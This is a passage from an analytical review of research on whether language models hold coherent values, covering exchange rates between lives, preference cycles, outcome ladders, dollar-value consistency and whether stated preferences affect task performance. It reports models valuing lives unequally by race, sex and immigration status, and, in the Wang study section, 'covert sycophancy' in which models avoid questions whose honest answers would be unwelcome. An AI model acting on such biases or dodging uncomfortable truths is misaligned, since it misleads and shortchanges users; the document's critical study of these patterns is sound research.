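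The two also disagreed about the phrase "who would otherwise die". According to Mazeika, the team added it to check that differences in healthcare between countries were not distorting the answers, and the utilities barely changed in size. He later argued that a question with this phrase clearly implies that only one group survives. nostalgebraist thought this contradicted the earlier statement that the options were not meant to exclude each other. The published code also suggested that the well-known chart came from a version without the phrase. nostalgebraist asked which version the chart used, but the discussion broke down without an answer.

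If the phrase really makes little difference, healthcare is a less likely explanation of the ranking. But the phrase only clarifies what happens to a group if nobody saves it, whereas nostalgebraist's version adds that saving one group means abandoning the other. Both findings can therefore be true.

Mazeika also said that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models write out their reasoning before answering, which would limit the claim further. He said the team planned to add this result to the paper. He compared the rates without and with written reasoning to the fast, intuitive thinking and the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists distinguish in people. He agreed that there "isn't a single utility function in the models", but maintained that they have utilities in a meaningful sense. On his account, how highly a model rates an outcome depends on how much computation it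 can use to consider it.

In an appendix to the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues repeat the claims about GPT-4o, with the same figure of roughly ten American lives. They do not compare answers with and without reasoning when they discuss exchange rates. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the prompts do not specify a baseline, but they do not apply this to the rates between lives. The paper also does not mention that Mazeika, its first author, expects the rates to shrink.

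The importance of the reasoning result depends on how people use models. A system that helps allocate medical care would probably reason first, but someone who needs a fast or cheap answer might switch reasoning off and get the quick judgement that the original experiment measured. The result would also be open to more than one interpretation. Reasoning may correct a careless association with a country's name, or it may let the model identify the question as one about nationality and apply the rule of equal treatment that its developers trained it to follow.

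### Reruns on newer models

In October 2025 a blogger called Arctotherium applied a similar method to about ten newer models to compare how they trade off lives by race, sex, religion and immigration status. This is one person's work and hasn't been formally reviewed, so the figures in the table are best treated as leads to check.

| Model | Exchange rate | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per Black life | 8 |
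| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per South Asian life | 18 |
| GPT-5 | White lives per non-white life | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Men's lives per woman's life | 4.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Men's lives per woman's life | about 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Skilled immigrants' lives per native-born American's life | 4.33 |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 treated all the other racial groups almost equally. Every model favoured women over men to some extent. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to equality across both race and sex. Because this matches Elon Musk's views, Arctotherium believes that the model's developer, xAI, intended it, but has no direct evidence.

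The most extreme figure comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which seemed to value undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly as officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. With a slope of 0.3, a ratio of 7,000 needs a utility gap of about 2.7, which is large but ordinary on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. The gap means that the model strongly and consistently prefers one group to the other, but few people would read it as a considered judgement that the deaths of 7,000 ICE officers are better than the death of one undocumented immigrant.

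Readers pointed out that most objections to the original experiment also apply to the reruns. One suggested that the rates reflect the tone in which people usually write about a group. If that is right, the gap between "mother" and "father" should be much smaller than the gap between "women" and "men", and models should value an "American with German ancestry" far more than someone described as "white". The same reader proposed questioning the Chinese models in a language other than English. These are good tests because they change the words while keeping the people largely the same.

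### A dashboard that ranks without quantities

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which went online in 2026, extends the approach to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries, and it asks about each pair in more than one way:

| Subject | What the questions ask |
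|---|---|
| People | Whom the model would work for and support; whose growing influence it would welcome; whom it trusts to do the right thing; whom it cares about more |
| Companies | Which it would work for and support; whose growing influence it would welcome; which it trusts to be a force for good |
| Countries | Whose growing influence it would welcome; which it trusts to be a force for good |

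The model receives each pair twice, once in each order, and gives a brief reason before choosing. Its separate reasoning mode is off. The Center for AI Safety discards refusals and converts the wins into Elo scores with a Bradley–Terry model.

The center says the dashboard follows the exchange-rate method, and its data files have "exchange_rates" in their names. But the dashboard contains no exchange rates in the earlier sense, because no question mentions a number of lives or an amount of anything else. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the model chooses one country over another with odds of ten to one, not that it would trade ten of the second country's citizens for one of the first's. The countries' scores don't concern their citizens' lives, and a person could distrust a government and still value its people's lives as much as anyone else's.

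The data include a separate rank for each person on every question, so the rankings can be compared. The center combines the answers into a single ranking for each subject, but its account of the method gives no measure of how closely the separate rankings agree. Disagreement would be hard to interpret because the questions cover different things, and someone can trust a judge more than a friend but care more about the friend. Close agreement would be more informative. It would suggest that a model's answers to every question depend on the same general liking for a person, as the reader's hypothesis about tone would also predict.

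The dashboard therefore doesn't show whether the newer models have stable exchange rates between lives. To find out, researchers would need to ask them the original kind of question, with numbers, and word the same choice in several ways.

### What survives a change of wording

The ratio is the least stable of the three things a rate contains. Spelling out the consequences reduced GPT-4o's rate between American and Japanese lives from 6.2 to 1.7, and Mazeika reports that reasoning has a similar effect. There is no good reason to treat either 10 or 1.7 as the true figure.

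The ranking is more robust. The order of all six groups with published rates stayed the same under nostalgebraist's rewording, which would be unlikely if the order were random. But six groups in one informal test are not much evidence, and the remaining gaps are small. nostalgebraist thinks some may be indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's ranking of countries also disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference".

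A preference can even reverse when the group's name changes, as Arctotherium's figures show for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and weighted them over 40 times as highly as native-born Americans. It ranked "illegal aliens" below native-born Americans and above only ICE officers. GPT-5 shows a smaller reversal, with reported ratios that equate an undocumented immigrant to two to three native-born Americans and an illegal alien to about a quarter of one.

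A utility function over outcomes would have to give the same people the same value, however they are described. The models' answers fit a ranking of descriptions, in which a sympathetic phrase scores high and a hostile one scores low. Alternatively, each phrase may lead the model to imitate a different kind of speaker, since "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" are associated with opposite sides of American politics. Either way, the effect could cause harm. If a model reacts this strongly to a group's name, whoever writes the prompt can influence which group it favours, deliberately or not.

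A better experiment could measure an exchange rate without the curves, by finding the point at which a model's choice changes. Researchers could offer one Japanese life against one, two, five, ten and twenty American lives, state in each option who survives and who dies, and repeat the series with reasoning switched on. A model with a real rate of ten to one would save the Japanese person until the number of Americans reached about ten, however the people were described.

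## Does coherence survive harder tests, and does it grow with scale?

A rewording changed GPT-4o's exchange rates but not its ranking of countries, so a test that checks only the order of outcomes can make a model look more coherent than one that also checks the amounts. The case that coherence grows with scale relies mainly on tests of order, especially the rate of preference cycles.

### What a low cycle rate measures

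Suppose a model chooses x over y with probability p(x, y) and makes each choice independently. Three choices form a cycle if the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse of all three:

P(cycle) = p(x, y)p(y, z)p(z, x) + p(y, x)p(z, y)p(x, z).

If every choice is a coin toss, each product is 1/8 and the chance of a cycle is 25 per cent. If the model instead ranks the options x, y, z and follows that order in each comparison with probability q, the two products are q²(1 − q) and q(1 − q)², and the chance of a cycle is their sum, q(1 − q).

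| How often each choice follows the order | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

From the second row down, the order stays the same and only the model's decisiveness changes. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, the rates are somewhat lower because x and z are further apart than the other pairs, but they fall with decisiveness in the same way.

Lowering the temperature has this effect too. If halving it raises the share of choices that follow the order from 73 to 88 per cent, as in the earlier example, the formula gives a cycle rate of about 10 per cent instead of 20, even though the model's scores haven't changed.

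A low cycle rate is still evidence that a model has an underlying ranking. A model that was certain of every choice but had no such ranking would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. But a fall from 9 to 1 per cent may reflect only greater decisiveness. In the original study by Mazeika and colleagues, models with higher exam scores are more confident in their choices and produce fewer cycles, and the two correlations are about equally strong. Wang and colleagues find the same two trends when models choose between real tasks.

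Researchers can test whether a model's choices follow a single ranking, separately from how decisive they are, by comparing its cycles with those that an equally decisive single ranking would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for choices between films. It compares the observed cycles with those from coin tosses and from artificial choices drawn from each model's fitted Bradley–Terry scores, using the same pairs and the same number of questions. More cycles than in the second baseline would be evidence against a single ranking, even if the raw rate were low.

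Even then, the variation could have more than one source. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that a rational chooser may have one ranking and make errors, or have several rankings and use a different one each time. Chawla and colleagues explore the second possibility with their mixture model.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A harder test is to improve one option and see whether the model becomes more likely to choose it. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) apply this principle to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They argue that researchers can always fit utilities to a fixed set of choices, so a meaningful test must check whether the preferences extend to new cases.

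Claude Opus 4.6 turned each outcome into a ladder of seven steps, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Only one valued property was supposed to change, in quality or severity rather than number. Under the instructions given to Opus, for example, a ladder could go from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five. After an audit, 100 ladders remained.

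The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. They ran 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order. Each combination of ladder and outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. The 16 configurations include three sizes of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Nemotron 3 Super, GLM-4.5 and several smaller models, some tested both with and without reasoning.

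The main measure is strict monotonicity, the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next. The researchers illustrate it with two invented curves:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because the model chooses step 5 slightly less often than step 4 against the same statement.

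On average, 59.5 per cent of curves pass, ranging from 10.1 per cent for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained as an assistant, to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when models compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they choose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the failures contradict the models' own rankings as well as the researchers' idea of what is better, and that earlier work overstated the coherence of models' values.

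The two results are more alike than their averages suggest. The direct comparisons include easy ones, such as step 1 against step 7, and only 6 of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours. If all the errors occurred between neighbours, models would get about 9 per cent of the neighbouring pairs wrong. We would expect a pass rate of 59.5 per cent if each of the six moves up the ladder had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip. Both averages could therefore result from the same difficulty in telling neighbouring steps apart.

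This explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.4 Standard, the full-size model. Without reasoning, it gets 99.0 per cent of direct comparisons right, so it can be wrong about at most 3.5 per cent of neighbours. But only 41.3 per cent of its curves pass, which corresponds to a dip in about one move out of seven. The model seems to rank two outcomes one way when it compares them directly and another way when it compares each with something else.

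Some dips may come from the ladders themselves. As part of the audit, GPT-5.5 repeatedly judged whether each move up a ladder cleanly improved the stated property. Of the original 146 ladders, only 9 had all six moves confirmed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. An inconclusive result did not exclude a ladder. The final 100 also had to pass two tests of whether GPT-5.5 ranked the steps in the intended order, so the order is probably right, but a step may still change more than the stated property.

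Pass rates also vary by subject. Without reasoning, they average 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species and 38 per cent for personal freedom. With reasoning, the averages are 89 and 39 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion and freedom in their training data. That is possible, but the comparison involves only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. The steps may also be easier to tell apart in some ladders than in others.

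### Small dips and flat curves

Under strict monotonicity, a curve that dips by two percentage points fails, just as a completely reversed curve does. Ajayi and colleagues therefore add three measures that tolerate small dips.

The isotonic fit finds the closest curve that never changes direction and calculates how much of the variation that curve explains. For the failing curve above, it replaces 50 and 48 with 49 and 49, and the result explains more than 99.9 per cent of the variation. The average across all models is 93 per cent. Falling curves can score as highly as rising ones, so a separate trend test checks the direction. It finds a statistically significant rise in 77.2 per cent of curves.

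The third measure is a prediction test. The researchers fit a regression to 80 per cent of the pairs in a ladder, using the step number and the identity of the outside statement, and then use it to predict the choices in the rest. The score is how often the regression assigns a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome than to one in which it didn't. The average score is 91.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent when the researchers shuffle the step numbers. The true step numbers improve the predictions significantly in 95.1 per cent of the combinations of ladder and model.

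Together, these measures show that most curves rise overall and many of the failures are local dips. The models respond to how good an outcome is, but their choices don't track every small improvement. This is compatible with a noisy utility function. Even a chooser whose true probabilities matched the passing curve would fail more than half the time with 20 independent answers per step, because the differences between steps are about as large as the chance variation.

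Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model nearly always gives the same answer to an identical prompt. This should reduce the role of chance, but it also makes the ten trials in each order near-copies of each other, and the trend test treats them as independent evidence. If the model's answer changes in one of the two orders, the win rate jumps by about 50 points. The researchers define a measure of whether a curve's dips could be due to chance, but report no results for it.

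A flat curve raises the opposite problem, because it passes without rising. If every version of a kayak loses to a cure for cancer, the win rate is zero at all seven steps, so it never falls. This is coherent, but it is no evidence that the model's preferences follow the improvements.

This matters most for Opus 4.6. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent of its curves pass, the highest share in the study, but only 58.0 per cent rise significantly, so at least 22 per cent pass without a significant rise. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, 79.5 per cent pass and 79.1 per cent rise significantly, so at least 58.6 per cent do both. At most 58.0 per cent of Opus 4.6's curves can do both, so it ranks first only because flat curves count as passes.

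Opus 4.6 can tell the steps apart, getting 98.2 per cent of direct comparisons right, but the differences seem too small to change many of its choices between a step and an outside statement. The trend test reveals this problem but doesn't solve it, because the published results give the share of curves that pass and the share that rise, but not the share that do both.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tests eight models in six scenarios that set the goal of maximising points against other objectives, and varies the intensity of each scenario. It uses a stricter standard, under which choices that don't change with intensity count against the model. Choices depend significantly on intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Only 15 of those 23 have an estimated switching point within the range of intensities tested.

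### What reasoning changes

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. The table shows how reasoning changed the share of curves that never dip and the share that rise significantly.

| Model | Never dip, without reasoning | Never dip, with reasoning | Rise, without reasoning | Rise, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
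| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning, all three GPT-5.4 models improve greatly on strict monotonicity. Nano with reasoning does better than Standard without it, which leads Ajayi and colleagues to suggest that reasoning matters more than scale. But the gains for Opus and Nemotron are small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid gets worse, so the large effect may be specific to the GPT-5.4 family.

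With reasoning, a smaller share of curves rises significantly in all six models. Some of the improvement in strict monotonicity may therefore come from flatter curves, as reasoning makes the models choose the same side at every step. Flatter curves can't explain the whole gain for Nano, because at most 25.3 per cent of its curves were both strictly monotonic and significantly rising without reasoning, and at least 35.0 per cent were with it. The figures for Mini and Standard don't show whether flatter curves explain the whole gain.

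The runs with and without reasoning also use different prompts. The reasoning prompt instructs the model to take its time and work through the question, while the other instructs it to answer with a single letter.

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning gives models access to an order they already have, rather than creating one. They argue that if reasoning created order, it should help most in the subjects where models are least coherent, but it helps least there. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard's pass rate rises from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. Across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, however, Nano starts lowest and gains most, as their argument would predict if reasoning created order. The results therefore don't clearly favour either explanation.

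### Dollar values that don't add up

The ladders test whether a model's choices move in the right direction. For a utility function in dollars, the amounts also have to be right. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests this with flights, apartments and hotels. The models receive a short description of a user's preferences, such as wanting a low fare above all, and judge what that user would pay.

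The researchers ask for the same information in two ways. One question asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other describes two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between the offers. If U is the dollar value of an item, and x and y cost p and q, the answer to the second question should be

(U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p).

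Suppose a model says a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight X and $520 for flight Y. If X costs $360 and Y costs $450, the traveller would be $40 better off with X and $70 better off with Y, so Y could cost $30 more before the two offers were equally good. If the model is asked how much more Y could cost and gives a very different answer, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

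Ford and colleagues fit a separate value to each item. They assume that an extra dollar always counts the same, but they assume nothing about how price relates to features such as flight time. The 300 questions are divided into nine groups by subject and user description, and each model answers every question 15 times. For five of the six models, the answers in all nine groups differ from what the best-fitting values predict by more than chance can explain. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the answers in four groups do.

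The table shows the typical misfit as a percentage of the average listed price. For 48 pairs of offers, the last two columns compare the two ways of estimating which offer is better and by how much.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Estimates differ | Estimates favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
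| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The two methods often give different amounts but seldom clearly differ on which offer is better. For flights and apartments, a single set of values is off by only a few per cent, which may be accurate enough for many purposes. The fit is much worse for hotels, but that test is also harder. It covers three kinds of room, rated from 0.5 to 5 stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000. It also uses only three values to fit 23 questions, compared with 19 values for 38 questions about flights.

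The number of pairs on which the estimates differ is a poor way to compare models. Qwen has the fewest such pairs but also the largest misfit for hotels. Its count is probably low because its answers vary more, which makes a real disagreement harder to distinguish from noise.

Ford and colleagues also compare a model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers along a series of intermediate offers. In an extra test on four such series, every model shows a larger discrepancy when the series has 8 or 16 steps than when it has 2. For GPT-OSS 120B, the discrepancy grows from 8 to 36 per cent of the average price. Rounding could cause this, because small errors at each step add up.

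The models judge what somebody else would pay, so the study doesn't directly test their own preferences. It does show that even recent, capable models don't automatically value things on one consistent dollar scale. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask what they would pay, and the study includes no human participants, so it doesn't show whether models are less consistent than people.

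### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster test models' own choices between investments, described only by their expected return and standard deviation. Their twelve models answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Besides the tests with identical portfolios, they check whether models:

- prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk
- reach a point of indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one
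- rank three portfolios transitively
- keep the same relative odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the list

All twelve models score 1.000, the maximum, on the first two tests, and between 0.857 and 1.000 on transitivity. The transitivity scores are better evidence of order than a low cycle rate, because they depend only on which portfolio the model is more likely to choose, not on how decisively it chooses. The test includes only triples in which the first two comparisons imply an answer to the third, so random preferences would score about 0.5.

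The choices also fit a simple utility function in which a single number represents risk aversion. This function explains 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the seven open-weight models' scores. Every model is risk-averse, though the strength of the aversion differs by a factor of nearly four. The choices are impressively orderly, but the task is narrow because a model only has to weigh two numbers.

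The last test, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, gives much weaker results, from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If D is the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios when the third appears, the score is

I = 2/(1 + exp(|D|)).

This formula penalises decisive models, even though decisiveness makes a model look better on cycle rates. Suppose the third portfolio raises the log odds of the favoured portfolio from 1 to 1.2 in one model and from 10 to 12 in another. In the first model, the favoured portfolio's probability rises from 73 to 77 per cent, and the score is 0.90. In the second, it stays above 99.99 per cent, but the score is only 0.24.

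A side experiment by Buchanan and Foster also supports this. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but different scales, so that a given difference in utility had one, two or four times as much effect on the log odds. As the scale increased, the independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496, while transitivity remained perfect. They suggest that a larger scale makes a model more sensitive to the details of each option, but it would lower the score anyway because of how the score is calculated.

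### Which kinds of coherence grow

The studies by Buchanan and Foster and by Ajayi and colleagues both include models of different sizes from the same family. Buchanan and Foster's pairs show different trends for order and for independence.

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Independence of a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
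| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 |

Transitivity rises or is already perfect in every pair. The independence score falls in three pairs and barely changes in the fourth. Greater decisiveness may explain some of those falls, so they don't establish that larger models are less coherent, but the independence scores don't show improvement either.

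The GPT-5.4 family shows a similar split. Without reasoning, Nano, Mini and Standard choose the better of two steps on the same ladder 95.8, 98.4 and 99.0 per cent of the time, and the number of ladders on which they make no mistake rises from 24 to 56 to 70. But strict monotonicity against outside statements is highest for Mini, both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, two much smaller models, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, do about as well on that measure as GPT-5.4 Standard does with reasoning.

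Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they don't test this. Three sizes of one model are too few to show that scale makes no difference. Their results don't directly contradict the original trends, because Mazeika and colleagues measured scale by exam scores and used different tests of coherence.

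Larger models therefore tend to make more decisive choices and order options better in direct comparisons, though the better ordering may partly come from understanding the options better. Reasoning substantially raises strict monotonicity in the GPT-5.4 family, but not reliably in other models. A stable exchange rate would require the strength of a model's preferences to stay consistent when the same options appear in a different question or alongside other alternatives. No study here shows that this consistency increases with scale.

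## Do the stated preferences predict what models do?

Coherence tests compare a model's answers with one another, so they do not show whether the preferences behind those answers affect anything else the model does, as a goal should. Someone who wants to protect a forest will say so in a survey, but will also act on it, for example by giving money, signing petitions or turning down work that would damage the forest. If a model's fitted utilities predict only which of two hypothetical outcomes it picks, they are weak evidence that it has a goal. The largest models also tend to name their highest-utility option when asked open-ended questions, but those questions are hypothetical too.

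### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good work

In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They promised models an outcome in return for good work and checked whether the models did better work for outcomes they had ranked highly.

They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved, grouped by religion, country or species, and in the fourth they were policy proposals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Some of this accuracy comes from the numbers, since a model will usually prefer saving 1,000 people to saving one, whatever their religion. But the average was still 92.1 per cent for the policy proposals, which involve no such numbers.

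Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and English translations of Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models, which did not see the promise, compared the two pieces in both orders and could declare a tie.

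Zhou and Ackerman tested other changes to the prompt with the same kind of comparison. In the table, 50 per cent means the change made no difference to quality.

| Prompt that produced the first piece | Prompt that produced the second piece | Wins for the first piece, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Highly ranked outcome | Ordinary prompt, with funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 |
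| Ordinary prompt plus an appeal for maximum effort | Ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The appeal for effort significantly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcomes did not significantly improve it in any of them.

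Zhou and Ackerman give no formal power analysis, but their figures allow a rough one. Of 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, 3,865 had a winner, or about 138 for each combination of model and task. Because Zhou and Ackerman corrected for testing 28 combinations, the preferred outcome had to win roughly 63 per cent of these comparisons in a typical combination for the result to be significant. A modest effect in a single combination could therefore go undetected.

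The overall average is much more precise. Judging by the width of its interval, the test would detect a true win rate of 53.5 per cent about four times in five. The top of the interval, 53.6 per cent, is 3.6 points above chance, compared with 27 points for the appeal. Any improvement in the work from preferred outcomes is therefore probably no more than about a seventh as large as the appeal's effect.

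The evidence on larger differences in utility is less conclusive. If utilities motivated the models, the higher-utility outcome should have won more often as the gap between the two outcomes widened. The researchers found no reliable trend, but the upper limit of their estimate allows for a win rate that rises from 50 per cent at the smallest gap to about 63 per cent at the largest.

### Why the rewards might have failed

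The models may have had no motive to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly. Alternatively, they may already have been doing their best, or they may not have believed the promise.

The first alternative is more plausible than it may seem. An agent that wanted the promised outcome would make an extra effort if

Δp × (U(outcome) − U(nothing)) > c,

where Δp is the resulting increase in its chance of winning and c is the cost of the effort. If effort costs a model nothing, it should do its best for any outcome it considers better than nothing. It would then work as hard to save one person as to save a thousand, and the comparison between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes would show no difference.

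But the models had room to improve, since appealing for more effort in the prompt produced clearly better work than the ordinary prompt did. A ceiling on performance therefore cannot explain why the highly ranked outcomes produced work no better than the ordinary prompt did.

However, the appeal may have worked as an instruction about style. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average and increased the use of rare words in three of the four tasks. The experiment shows that the models could produce work the judges liked better, but not that they knew how to do so without being asked.

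It is harder to rule out that the models did not believe the sponsor's promise. They may have treated the sponsor as part of a fictional setting, especially since the prompt also told them to focus solely on the task. The result for harmful outcomes is some evidence against this, because a promised consequence did change the quality of the work there. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful causes, and a mention of one could lower the quality of the writing even if the model did not believe the promise. The researchers did not ask the models whether they believed it, or vary how credible it was. Allowing models to reason before writing essays made no difference.

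A reward would be more credible if the experimenters could deliver it within the same conversation, such as letting the model choose its next task when its work is good enough. If that reward also had no effect, disbelief would be a much weaker explanation.

The lack of a motive seems the most likely explanation for these seven models, at least for the quality of their work. The preferences can still be meaningful, just as a professional translator may have strong political views and translate equally well for every client. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar split in earlier work by Slama and colleagues (2026), where models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance. Preferences may influence what a model chooses more than how well it performs a task.

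### Choosing a task and then doing it

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues asked 20 models from ten developers to choose between tasks and then start on the chosen one.

| Choice | Material | Choices per model |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter or longer version of one task | Three tedious tasks, such as sorting words, and three creative ones, such as inventing metaphors | 900 |
| Which of two questions to answer | 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 artificial ones | 900 |
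| Which of two work assignments to begin | 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks | 720 |

In the first experiment, the longer version always had twice as many items, for example 40 temperatures to convert instead of 20. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both kinds of task had equally long outputs, so a general preference for producing less text cannot explain the difference. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the difference correlated strongly with capability (0.83). Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

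Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models could instead be avoiding mistakes, since only the tedious tasks have correct answers. A model has more chances to make a mistake when sorting 160 words than when sorting 80, whereas a weak metaphor is not strictly wrong. More capable models might choose short lists because they are better at anticipating mistakes. Adding a tedious task with no wrong answers, or a creative one with strict rules, would help separate the two explanations.

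The second experiment produced a stronger pattern, in which models avoided questions whose honest answers would probably be unwelcome. In the pooled results, a question rated high for "uncomfortable truth" scored 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar question at the baseline level, so it would lose about 86 per cent of comparisons between the two. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by answering a different question. Models also avoided obscene questions and preferred those that gave them more opportunity to be helpful.

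The same models made the choices and rated the questions, which weakens the case for calling this sycophancy. A model that tends to avoid a question for some other reason may also be more likely to rate it as uncomfortable. Different models' ratings agreed only moderately. The avoidance is still relevant in practice because a system that can choose which requests to handle might neglect the ones where honesty matters most.

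In the third experiment, models generally preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about industries (the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53) than about types of question (0.79).

### The correction for position and the trend with capability

Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest order effect. When two work assignments were equally attractive, the odds were 257 to 1 that it would choose the one presented first. After Wang and colleagues corrected the preference scores for such effects, the correlation between capability and strength of preference was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work assignments.

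The researchers counted cycles from the original choices, so the correction does not apply to them. A model that often picks the first option can produce a cycle simply because of the order in which the pairs appear. On the questions, more capable models had cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding the six models with the strongest position biases, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer significant. On the work assignments, removing seven such models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

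Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever caused it. That is reasonable for judging how reliably a model behaves. But a position bias is not evidence about whether the model ranks the tasks themselves, so the filtered figures are more relevant to whether it has a utility function. The filtered figures support a trend towards fewer cycles for questions but not for work assignments.

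### Whether the work is a real stake

Wang and colleagues use the work itself as the stake, where economists would offer people money. In the GDPval experiment, they cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had not been told this when they chose.

For a person, sorting 160 words instead of 80 takes longer and may be boring. A model produces more tokens, but the extra work doesn't keep it from doing something else, and nobody has shown that producing more tokens is bad for it. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, a model that consistently picks the shorter list prefers it, whether or not long lists are unpleasant. But this difference between people and models matters if researchers want to trust these choices more than hypothetical ones on the grounds that the model has something to lose.

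Researchers could test whether having to do the chosen task affects the model's choice by repeating the same pairs of tasks and telling the model that it will not have to do either. If it chose the same tasks in both versions, having to do the work would have made no difference. None of the three experiments includes this comparison.

There is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond forced choice, because what models write freely helps to predict which questions they pick. Wang and colleagues let each model write 20 essays about anything it liked, and an AI annotator described 84 per cent of the essays as contemplative. They then used another model to write questions that would invite similar texts, which became the 20 artificial questions in the second experiment. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine types of real question.

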